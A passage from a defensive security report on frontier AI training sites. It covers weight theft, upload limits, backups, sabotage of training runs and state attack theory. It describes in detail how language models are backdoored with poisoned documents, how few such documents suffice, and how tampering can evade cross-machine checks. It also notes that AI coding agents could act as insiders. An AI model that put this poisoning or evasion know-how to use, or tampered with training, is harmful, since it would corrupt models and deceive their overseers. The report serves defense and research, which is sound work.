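They also need to know whether the intruder took the weights alone or a full checkpoint. In the 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, the weights take up only 2 terabytes. Most of the rest is optimizer state, which a thief doesn't need to run the model but could use to continue training it if he had a large cluster. For research documents, the amount of data taken is a poor measure of the loss, and the lab should assume that the intruder understood everything he opened.

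Staff can immediately disable any password they know was stolen. They should replace all the other credentials together, after saving the evidence, because an intruder who keeps one working credential may be able to steal the new ones. The training software uses its own credentials for storage and scheduling, and changing them carelessly could stop the run, so engineers should rehearse the change. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends an established response procedure that includes quickly revoking access, both to deter insiders and to contain them sooner.

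The lab should report to the government once it has good reason to think that weights or important secrets have been stolen, without waiting to learn who took them. Officials may have seen the same intruder elsewhere. The law may set a deadline, but the lab should also have its own written triggers and a named contact, so that nobody has to argue about reporting during the incident.

If someone steals a checkpoint, the lab still has a copy and can test it with its safeguards removed to judge what the thief could do with it. A checkpoint from day 20 of a 90-day run may be much less capable than the finished model. If the tests show that it is good at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, the lab can warn the likely targets. The lab should also check whether the thief could use the weights to find ways around the safeguards of related models that the lab still offers to customers.

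Stopping a training run after a theft does not recover what was stolen, and leaving 100,000 accelerators idle costs $4.8 million a day. But if the intruder still has access, each further day of training gives him a better model to steal. The lab could reasonably continue the run while the site is cut off, and pause it if connections must be restored before investigators have closed the intruder's route. If he could also change files, the lab may have to return to a checkpoint from before the break-in.

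### Limiting how fast data can leave

A lab may not detect the thief at all while he is copying. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a defense that does not depend on detection. Model weights are very large compared with emails or source code, so a limit on outbound data might stop them from leaving while ordinary traffic continues. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, which gives

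16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit per second

16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, at 1 megabit per second

At the lower speed, a thief who began on the first day of a 90-day run would have less than half the file by the end. In practice he would get less, because the weights change at every step and pieces copied on different days would not fit together, so he would have to use a single saved checkpoint. If the lab deletes each checkpoint after 30 days, he can get out only about a sixth of its weights in that time, unless he can hide a 2-terabyte copy inside the site.

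*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* describes such limits as a way to give the lab time to detect the thief and respond. Anthropic already includes them in its security measures, according to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

A thief can shorten that time by compressing the weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the 185 days to 46, and sixteenfold compression would cut them to less than 12. A lab should therefore base its limit on the size of the compressed model. It also has to search people and equipment at the door, because a drive that holds 2 terabytes fits in a pocket.

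The limit does almost nothing to protect research secrets. The jury found that Ding had taken two thousand pages. That many pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, which would take 48 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second.

Training sites can accept a tight limit on outbound data more easily than sites that serve customers, because they normally send out mostly logs and measurements, while a serving site has to send out every answer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing those answers before they leave the data center. Text generally compresses better than weights do, so a lab could lower the limit without cutting off its users.

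### Keeping copies without opening a way out

A bandwidth limit low enough to stop a thief from copying the weights also stops the lab from sending its own backups to another site. At 1 megabit per second, a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take about 1,300 days to transfer. No intermediate speed solves the problem. A daily copy needs at least 1.3 gigabits per second, and at that speed the weights, which make up a seventh of the checkpoint, could be copied out in 3.4 hours.

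*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, requires all systems with direct access to the most sensitive models to sit inside a "Weight Enclave", a separate network within a single facility. Hardware limits the data leaving the enclave, so that the limit holds even if other defenses fail. Each lab sets the limit according to the size of its models. A lab may have enclaves at several sites but may not connect them directly by network, and any transfer too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

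This would probably rule out the usual way of splitting a run across two sites, in which the sites exchange data at every step. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and speculate that the sites could use reinforcement learning and exchange their updates once a day by courier.

Finished models are easier to isolate than models still in training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that run trained models behind data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and concludes that companies could build such sites with existing technology. But the design requires fixed software, and engineers often change the code during a training run.

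A courier is fast enough for backups. If writing the drives, carrying them to the other site and checking them takes 12 hours, a lab that sends a courier daily can lose at most 36 hours of work, or $7.2 million. A daily copy over a fast network would limit the loss to $4.86 million, so the courier adds about $2.3 million to the maximum loss, and only if the site is lost.

Weekly trips may be the better choice in peacetime. They raise the average loss in a disaster from $4.8 million to $19.2 million, but if each guarded trip costs $10,000, they save about $0.5 million over 60 days. At that price, daily trips are worth the extra cost only if the chance of losing the site in those 60 days is above roughly 3.6 percent. Weekly trips also give a thief fewer chances to intercept the drives. The lab should switch to daily trips when war is near or after a threat against the site.

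The encryption key, which the lab keeps apart from the drives, must survive the loss of the training site. The lab can split the key among five people in different places, so that any three of them, but no fewer, can restore it. It can then store the drives in a guarded vault, which is much cheaper to secure than a second data center.

A lab that mainly fears criminals and insiders could instead use a dedicated encrypted line to one guarded backup site and tightly limit all its other connections. The training servers must have no access to the equipment that fixes the line's destination, so that an intruder on those servers could use the line to send the weights only to the backup site. This would keep the loss of work small without couriers. It would not satisfy the draft standard, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance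 line against the most capable states.

With either method, the lab has to decrypt the checkpoint somewhere to resume the run. If the alternate site meets only SL3 and the original met SL5, moving there exposes the model to attackers the lab had spent heavily to keep out. Senior managers should decide before the run whether to accept that exposure or wait for a site as secure as the original, because the pressure to restart will be strong once 100,000 accelerators are out of action.

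## Hidden sabotage of a training run: experiments and precedents

An intruder who can read a lab's files may also be able to change them. If they do, the training run continues as usual, and the lab uses weeks of computing on a damaged model. In *AI Integrity*, a report for IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) divide these attacks into two types. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model less capable or less efficient. In model subversion, the attacker plants behavior that serves their own purposes, such as a coding assistant that writes insecure software when it recognizes a government project. Such hidden behavior, called a backdoor, may stay dormant until a particular phrase or context triggers it.

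Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage fairly easy to detect because a weaker model does worse on tests. This is true of severe damage, but a lab has no undamaged version of a frontier model for comparison, and it may blame its own design if a new model is slightly disappointing.

### Where tampering can enter

Training data is the part of a training run that outsiders can reach most easily. Labs collect much of their pre-training text from the public web, so an attacker can post documents there and hope they get past the lab's filters. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories and later used it to get around the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 model. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, which is thin evidence of what happened inside DeepSeek's training. Data for the later phases of training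 comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first.

Someone with access to the site or its software could also plant an error in the training code, weaken the data filters, or replace a checkpoint with a poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne think planted bugs in training infrastructure are quite plausible but leave them out of their analysis, so their report is least helpful on the kind of attack that most concerns a training site. They also count AI agents as possible insiders, since labs already use them to write code.

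At least one company has admitted that an insider interfered with training. ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting the training of a research model, but denied that this had affected its commercial models.

### Poisoned documents

The best experimental evidence on poisoned data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained all four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text, a trigger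 phrase and gibberish. They trained each combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents three times, producing 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data.

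The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished 8-billion-parameter model (trained it further on a small set of examples). This time the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

These experiments leave several steps between 250 documents and a compromised commercial model:

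- A dataset of 50 trillion tokens is about 190 times larger than the largest one in the experiments. If 250 documents still sufficed, the poison would be one token in 119 million, but nobody has shown that they would.
- Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that follows pre-training. In a separate test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.
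- Writing gibberish is a simple behavior. A backdoor that makes a model plant subtle flaws in software may need many more examples.
- The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas an outsider would first have to get them past the lab's filters.

The study is also weak evidence for sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's sense, because the poisoned models wrote normally without the trigger, as the attack intended. The experiments show that a small amount of poison can hide a behavior in a model, but making the whole model worse could take far more. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of national AI power by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, who nevertheless treat the study's result as a sign that contaminating a rival's data would be a cheap way to hold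 it back.

Filters help, but perhaps less than a lab would hope. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would be only about 0.0003 percent of a 100-trillion-token dataset. Their calculation assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. But documents that share a trigger resemble one another, so a filter might catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

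Recent work suggests that skilled attackers could poison training data without being detected. In *Phantom Transfer*, a paper described by Banerjee and Aarne, a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when it was told exactly how the attack worked. Another paper, on "inductive backdoors", found that a model can infer both the trigger and the bad behavior from examples that contain neither. Banerjee and Aarne know of no method for detecting either attack in the data. Both attacks concern the later phases of training, which use small private datasets, so a lab should guard those datasets at least as closely as its web text.

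### Chips that return wrong results

Before a lab suspects sabotage, it has to consider defective hardware, which corrupts training runs regularly. Google estimated that silent data corruption could affect its Gemini training every week or two. At the rate in Meta's Llama 3 log, silent data corruption would interrupt a 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs about 61 times. At the rate from Meta's later job, which also includes other numerical errors, there would be about 141 interruptions. Both figures exclude undetected corruption.

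*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis in which Meta found silent corruption on about one machine in 1,000. At that rate, a dozen of the 12,500 servers in a 100,000-GPU cluster might be defective.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied how servers that silently make calculation errors affect a model. They obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests and trained the same model on each one alongside a healthy server. Their software fixed the order of every calculation, so healthy servers produced identical results and any difference had to come from the defect. Three of the faulty servers made no errors in the first test. On the worst server, almost 3 percent of the values in one part of the calculation were wrong. The errors often came in bursts, with long error-free periods between them.

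The faulty servers distorted the correction to the weights by at most about 5 percent in any single step. During pre-training, the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, stayed close to normal, but the weights drifted away from those of the model trained on healthy servers. Most models fine-tuned on the faulty servers turned out about as good as those fine-tuned on healthy ones, but some had sudden jumps in the loss that in a few cases ruined the weights.

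A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a run is clean. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *TrainSDC* by deliberately flipping bits in different parts of two models. Some errors caused a large jump in the loss, but the effect faded as training continued. Errors in the calculations that decide which words the model attends to caused only modest jumps but did the most lasting damage, so an attacker who knew this would prefer them. Both models had fewer than 150 million parameters, and larger ones may react differently.

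Engineers can separate most hardware faults from tampering by repeating the suspicious step on other machines. If the odd result disappears, a chip was probably at fault, and they can remove the server and keep it for examination. If the result comes back, they should check the code and data, where an honest mistake is still more likely than an attack. If several servers start making similar errors after the same software update or chip delivery, that would be a reason to call the security team.

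### Stuxnet and fast16

States have sabotaged technical programs with false data for about two decades. The United States and Israel created Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a Dutch mole installed it in 2007, and nobody detected it for three years. It was discovered only after it had spread to other sites and crashed computers there. Even after its discovery it did further harm, because Iranian engineers no longer trusted their equipment.

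Stuxnet attacked machinery, so for a training site it is mainly a warning about the control systems for cooling and power. An operator can protect against false readings with a few separate temperature and power sensors that report over their own line.

The fast16 malware is a closer precedent because it corrupted computation. The security company SentinelOne described it in April 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), its main components date from July and August 2005, and it altered the results of engineering software. It also copied itself across a network so that every computer at a facility would produce equivalent wrong answers.

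SentinelOne could only suggest which programs the malware targeted. Symantec's *Fast16* later identified two, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The malware acted only when someone simulated the kind of implosion that sets off a nuclear weapon, and then reported a lower pressure than the software had calculated. Engineers would have concluded that their design had failed. Rerunning the simulation on another computer would have given the same false result.

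The target of the fast16 malware was probably Iran, though David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that he could not rule out North Korea or Syria. His institute's analysis, reproduced in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, describes a sustained operation over several years. According to Zero Day, the United States, Israel or an ally probably created the malware. The claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet is misleading, because Stuxnet was already in development in 2005. More importantly, Symantec says it is unclear how the victims reacted, so the case shows what a state built and apparently used, but not how much it achieved.

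Several features of fast16 would carry over to model training. An attacker who changes shared software can make every machine err in the same way, so checks that compare machines with one another would miss the error. The damage can also look like a failed idea, and frontier researchers expect many ideas to fail. The attackers also adapted as their victims changed software versions. Symantec found code tailored to up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added support for one older version after supporting a newer one. The engineers may have gone back to the old version because they distrusted the new one, leading the attackers to target the old version too.

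In other ways a training run is a harder target. The simulation programs were commercial products that an attacker could buy and study, whereas a lab writes much of its own training code and changes it often. Training also corrects some errors, as Xia and colleagues found in their experiments. And labs can estimate from smaller runs how well a large one should perform, so they would at least question a persistent shortfall.

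### Detecting tampering

The most direct check is to repeat a sample of the training steps elsewhere and compare the results. Suppose a run takes 20 seconds per step on 100,000 accelerators and saves its state every 100 steps, or every 33 minutes. A separate cluster of 1,000 accelerators could load each save and repeat the next step, which would also take about 33 minutes plus loading time. The cluster would make almost 300 checks a week for 1 percent of the cost of the run, or $48,000 a day. If tampering affected one step in 100, the lab would have about a 95 percent chance of catching it within a week. If it affected one step in 1,000, the chance would be about 25 percent within a week and 70 percent within a month.

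The lab should vary the timing of the saves, since an attacker who could predict which steps the lab will repeat would leave those alone. Different people should also build the checking cluster's software from reviewed code. If that cluster ran a copy of the main cluster's software, it would repeat the tampering, as a second computer did under fast16.

Exact comparison requires calculations that give identical results every time. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because small rounding differences depend on the order of operations. Ma and colleagues achieved identical results on single servers. A lab that cannot do so across a large cluster has to allow a margin of difference, and tampering that changes the results by less than that margin will pass the check.

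**Comparing machines during the run.** Xia and colleagues measure how strongly each worker's signals grow from layer to layer and compare the result with the median of the other workers. When errors in a calculation would do lasting damage, they run it twice and compare short fingerprints of the results. If something looks wrong, the software repeats the step. In tests on models of about a billion parameters, this slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent, or about 1.5 to 6 days over a 90-day run. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a lighter method that checks for unusual updates to the model and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. This limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

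These methods suit defective chips but not altered code. Xia and colleagues assume that a fault will not affect both runs of a calculation identically, but altered code would.

**Signed records.** A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Before the run, the lab can record a hash for each piece of training data and each version of the code, and have two people sign the list. During the run, the lab can sign each checkpoint as soon as it is saved and verify the signature before loading the checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints as the main defense against someone swapping in a poisoned model. They also suggest using storage that nobody can overwrite and planting known bad documents to test whether the data filters still catch them.

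They would ideally also keep a full record of each step, but admit that storage would be a problem. Saving a 14-terabyte checkpoint at each of 4,320 steps a day would take 60 petabytes a day. The hashes, random seeds and order of the data take up very little space and, with a nearby checkpoint, are enough to repeat a step.

Storage errors can also change a file's hash, so a changed hash does not prove an attack. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a 2007 study in which the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes of data and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted. At that rate, 200 terabytes of training data would contain about a quarter of a megabyte of accidental damage, compared with about 1.7 megabytes for the experiment's 250 poisoned documents. Investigators therefore have to look at what changed, since a failing disk produces random bytes, while an attacker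 has to write something that a model can learn from. A valid signature shows only that a file is the one the lab approved, and the lab may have approved poisoned data.

**Held-out tests.** At each checkpoint, the lab can measure the model on text and problems kept out of the training data. The tests should run on separate machines, and the lab should write down the expected scores in advance so nobody can explain away a shortfall. These tests are good at detecting a general loss of ability, but they often miss backdoors because the testers would have to guess the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne say that examining the model's internal workings can often reveal backdoors that such tests miss, but an attacker can design a backdoor to escape that too.

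### Returning to a clean checkpoint

Once the lab suspects tampering, it should stop automatically deleting old checkpoints, because it might otherwise erase the last clean one during the investigation. If an intruder changed the data or code 21 days ago and the lab keeps only the last seven days of checkpoints, all of them are tainted.

A lab can cover a longer period with few copies by spacing them out, for example at ages of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 days. The 16-day copy would contain five days of tampering, so the lab would have to go back to the 32-day copy and repeat 11 days of good work along with the 21 days of tampered work. In the table, the lab discovers the tampering on day 60, computing costs $4.8 million a day, and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

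| Checkpoints kept | Newest clean copy | Work to repeat | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 7 days | None | 60 days, $288 million | $1,960 |
| Aged 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 days | 32 days old | 32 days, $154 million | $1,680 |
| One from every day | 21 to 22 days old | Up to 22 days, $106 million | $16,800 |

Even the spaced-out schedule would work less well in practice than in theory, because a copy that is 16 days old today will be 17 days old tomorrow. One workable rotation keeps the two latest copies from days whose numbers are multiples of 1, of 2, of 4, and so on up to 32. On day 52, it would hold copies from days 52, 51, 50, 48, 40, 32 and 0. If tampering had begun on day 31, the newest clean copy would be the untrained model from day 0.

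Keeping a copy from every day avoids this problem. It costs about $15,000 a month more and saves $48 million in the example, so most labs should keep daily copies for the whole run. Spaced-out copies make sense where storage is scarce, as in a guarded vault that receives drives by courier. In either case, the old copies must be inaccessible to anyone who can alter the run, or an intruder could corrupt them too.

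To find the last clean checkpoint, investigators can start with the middle one. They load it on machines with freshly built software, repeat some of the steps that followed it using the recorded data, and compare the results with the originals. If the results match, tampering probably began later; if they differ, it began earlier. Each test halves the range, so searching 60 daily checkpoints takes about six tests. Tampering that acts only under certain conditions, as fast16 did, could be absent from the steps they repeat, so it is prudent to go back one or two checkpoints further than the tests suggest.

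This search does not work for poisoned data, because the original software would have processed the bad documents correctly. The lab instead needs its record of which documents the model was trained on at each step. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly over a 90-day run, the model would have trained on the first within a day or so and the hundredth on day 36. In the experiment, 100 poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor, which suggests that a checkpoint from before day 36 might be usable once the lab has removed the remaining poisoned documents. That is a guess based on one simple backdoor in much smaller models, and a cautious lab would return to a checkpoint from before the first poisoned document.

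Whatever the cause, the lab has to close the intruder's way in before it resumes training. Otherwise the intruder can tamper with the run again after it restarts from the old checkpoint, much as the attackers behind fast16 seem to have followed their victims to an old version of their software.

### Starting again from nothing

A lab has to start over if no checkpoint predates the tampering, or if it cannot work out when the tampering began. Starting over is also the simplest choice early in a run. If the lab discovers an intruder on day 5, it loses at most five days of training by restarting, and a long search for a clean checkpoint could take more time than it saves.

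The decision is harder when the lab has an old checkpoint that is probably clean. Discarding a checkpoint from day 28, for example, would cost another 28 days of computing, or $134 million. If the lab thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the checkpoint is tainted, starting over is worthwhile only if a tainted model would do more than $1.34 billion of damage, which is unlikely for sabotage. The lab can continue from the checkpoint, measure the model's abilities during training, and start over if they fall short.

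A suspected backdoor calls for more caution, since no test can show that it is absent. Further training on clean data might weaken it, but Souly and colleagues found that this happened slowly and at different rates for different poisoning methods. If the model will write software for banks or armed forces, the damage could easily exceed $1.34 billion, and the lab should start over. The lab might accept the risk for a model that it will use only for internal research, under close monitoring.

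Restarting training with the same poisoned data or altered code would produce the same model again. Before restarting, the lab should reinstall the training software from reviewed sources on wiped machines, verify the data against records from before the break-in, and replace any hardware it cannot account for. This could take weeks. In the meantime, the lab can use the accelerators for less sensitive work, but only on servers the investigators have finished with.

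## Would a rival state sabotage a training facility? Theory and expert interviews

There is no public proof that any government has attacked a frontier training run in peacetime, so planners have to judge whether one would from strategic theory and interviews with people who know how such operations work.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known theory comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a race to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four steps:

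1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might dominate every rival, even those with nuclear weapons.
2. Rivals will recognize this and treat such a project as a threat to their survival.
3. They can stop it, because frontier training depends on large, fragile sites. They would begin with espionage, move on to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and strike the data centers physically if all else failed.
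4. A state that expects this response will not make a bid for dominance.

They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in retaliation. The comparison is loose because under MAIM the rival attacks first, before the project succeeds. The first three steps matter most for a lab because, if they are right and the fourth is wrong, the threats fail to deter and the sabotage happens.

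Critics have questioned every step. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question the first step, doubting that any country will get far enough ahead to dominate. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal the models it lacked. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a short lead could become a very large one once AI systems carry out AI research without human help (an "intelligence recursion"). Nobody can settle this in advance, but fear of a recursion is enough to give a rival a motive for sabotage.

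### Seeing the danger and drawing a line

A rival also has to know when to act. In the commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can count chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less computing than its American competitors. Arnold also describes the opposite mistake, in which China stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud service and American analysts take it for a race to superintelligence. Each side has a reason to strike first if it fears that the other is about to.

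Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to attacks by mistake. They attribute this risk to the race itself, and argue that inspections and regular talks between governments would reduce it. This is a fair defense of their policy, but until such inspections exist, a rival might still attack a site where nothing unusual is happening.

China can probably see more of American labs' work than the United States can see of Chinese labs' work. According to AI Frontiers, security at American labs is lax, while Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate. An American lab should therefore assume that a rival knows roughly what it is training and where.

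Wildeford and Delaney also argue that AI development has no clear line that a rival could enforce. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, and no single advance may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the line and add that a threat can work even if the line is inexact. They point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that the threat worked, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

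A recursion would also be hard to see from outside, because the same chips in the same building could switch from ordinary work to automated research. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could finish within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. If they are right about the line, a site's danger depends on both how many chips it has and how it uses them. A lab that plans to automate its research should prepare for sabotage before the automation starts, even if it has completed several large training runs undisturbed.

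### Whether sabotage would pay

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would delay a project for long, because its owners could rebuild the site or move the run elsewhere. The delay depends heavily on the lab's preparations. Suppose a run has 30 days of work left when an attack disables the site. With an off-site copy, two weeks to move and an alternate site half as fast, the lab finishes after 74 days, a delay of 44 days. With no alternate site and repairs that take six months, the delay is about 180 days. That would roughly cancel a six-month lead, whereas a 44-day delay would cancel only about a quarter of it. Even the longer delay would affect only one lab, and its competitors in the same country could carry on.

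An attacker may also run out of methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question whether repeated sabotage would remain possible as defenders discover and block each technique.

Critics at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, argue that a state would lose its AI program whether it gave in to the threat of sabotage or defied it, so it may as well defy it. But Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threat to especially dangerous work such as a recursion. A state that avoided this work could keep the rest of its program, so it would lose much less by giving in than Rehman and his colleagues suppose. The threat would also force a defiant state to divert money from research to protection.

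The most serious doubt concerns escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data center would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

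A simple calculation shows how these disputes affect the rival's choice. Let *q* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project will come to dominate it if left alone, *s* the chance that an attack prevents this, *L* the harm of being dominated, and *C* the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. The attack pays if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Nobody knows these values, so this example uses invented ones to show the pattern. *L* is 100. Covert sabotage has a 10 percent chance of success and a cost of 1, while a missile strike has a 60 percent chance of success and a cost of 30.

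| Rival's estimate of the danger (*q*) | Net gain from covert sabotage | Net gain from a missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −27 |
| 30% | 2 | −12 |
| 60% | 5 | 6 |

If the rival sees a 5 percent chance of danger, it does best to leave the site alone. At 30 percent, covert sabotage is worthwhile even though it will probably fail, because the rival loses so little by trying. A strike becomes the better choice only when the rival is fairly sure of the danger.

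History partly fits this pattern. Barnett and Scher list American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's during the Second World War. They observe that even such sabotage has typically happened in wartime, and that destroying data centers would dramatically escalate tensions between the United States and China.

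The 2026 strikes on data centers also took place during existing wars. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes the Iranian attack on Amazon's sites as retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Ukraine was already at war with Russia when it struck Yandex. These cases show that a state at war will attack data centers, but they provide very little evidence about whether a state at peace would attack one to hold back a rival's AI.

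### The Gladstone investigation

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI and security, investigated how easily an attacker could disable a data center. For the firm's report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and data center builders. In November 2024, they also toured a data center housing AI clusters while former special forces soldiers looked for weaknesses.

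One of these soldiers said that a strike on a key component could cost less than $20,000. The site's head of security, asked how long such a strike would put it out of action, answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. They added that many critical components are on back-order for several years.

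The published report blacks out the component, the weapon and most details of the site. The redactions are sensible, since the details would help an attacker, but they prevent outsiders from checking the claim. Outsiders cannot tell whether other data centers have the same weakness, whether the operator could borrow a spare part, or whether anyone has tested the attack. The soldier assumed the attacker already had the necessary parts, so the price may exclude them. It probably also excludes the cost of scouting the site and getting people there.

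The claim therefore combines one expert's estimate of the price with another's estimate of the repair time, and both experts were well placed to judge. Amazon's outages in the Gulf have lasted longer than six months, but those sites lost far more than one component.

In the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo adds that Harris and Harris heard of a real attack on one component of an American AI data center. The attack failed, but it would have shut the site for months if it had succeeded. Harris and Harris did not name the company or the component, so this account is equally hard to check.

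An operator can use the finding without knowing the secret details. Harris and Harris say that simple, inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack, and they recommend that builders hire people with experience of such operations to look for weaknesses at the design stage. A similar inspection of an existing site could start by identifying the single part whose destruction would stop everything for longest.

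The investigation also covers sabotage through suppliers. Harris and Harris say that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that an attacker could use to gain access. They also worry about baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power and keep working when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of them, so a single compromised supplier could affect machines at many sites, including the alternate site. China could also slow American projects by delaying exports of generators and transformers. If it did this after an attack, repairs would take much longer than the operator had planned.

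### AI capacity as a set of targets

Data centers are only one place to attack a country's AI program. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, maps what a country needs to build AI: accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Its model is a diagram of causes and effects at the scale of a server cabinet, a data center and a whole country. Each country tries to increase its own supply of these inputs and may try to reduce its rival's.

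In the model, a shortage of one input can hold back growth even if the others are plentiful. A country with plenty of AI chips but too little electricity, for example, would gain nothing from more chips. A well-informed attacker would therefore look for an input that is already scarce and slow to replace, which might be a substation or a water supply outside the lab's fence. Clancy and Naugle also suggest that a rival could encourage local opposition to data centers and to the power and water projects that serve them. A lab would struggle to tell such a campaign from ordinary protest, and should answer its neighbors' complaints on their merits either way.

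The model cannot yet rank these targets, because it does not calculate how much damage each attack would do. Clancy and Naugle call it preliminary and plan to turn it into a numerical simulation. The current version also leaves out data poisoning and the effect of security measures. Planners can use it as a checklist of what their site depends on, but not to decide how much to spend protecting each item.

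### Forms of attack and signs of warning

None of this evidence gives a probability of attack. Theory describes motives, the interviews describe what experts think is possible, and the known strikes on data centers come from wars. But a planner can calculate how likely an attack would have to be to justify a precaution. Suppose a spare for a vulnerable component costs $5 million and would cut an outage from 180 days to 14. If idle accelerators cost $4.8 million a day, using the spare saves about $797 million. It is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above roughly 1 in 160, whether the cause is sabotage or an ordinary breakdown.

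In peacetime, a lab should mainly expect espionage and covert tampering with its code, data, suppliers or control systems, because these are cheap and easy to deny. A cheap physical attack on an exposed component is also plausible if the attacker thinks it can avoid blame. Missiles and large drone attacks are mainly a danger in or near a war. A lab that operates in several countries should therefore set precautions separately for each site.

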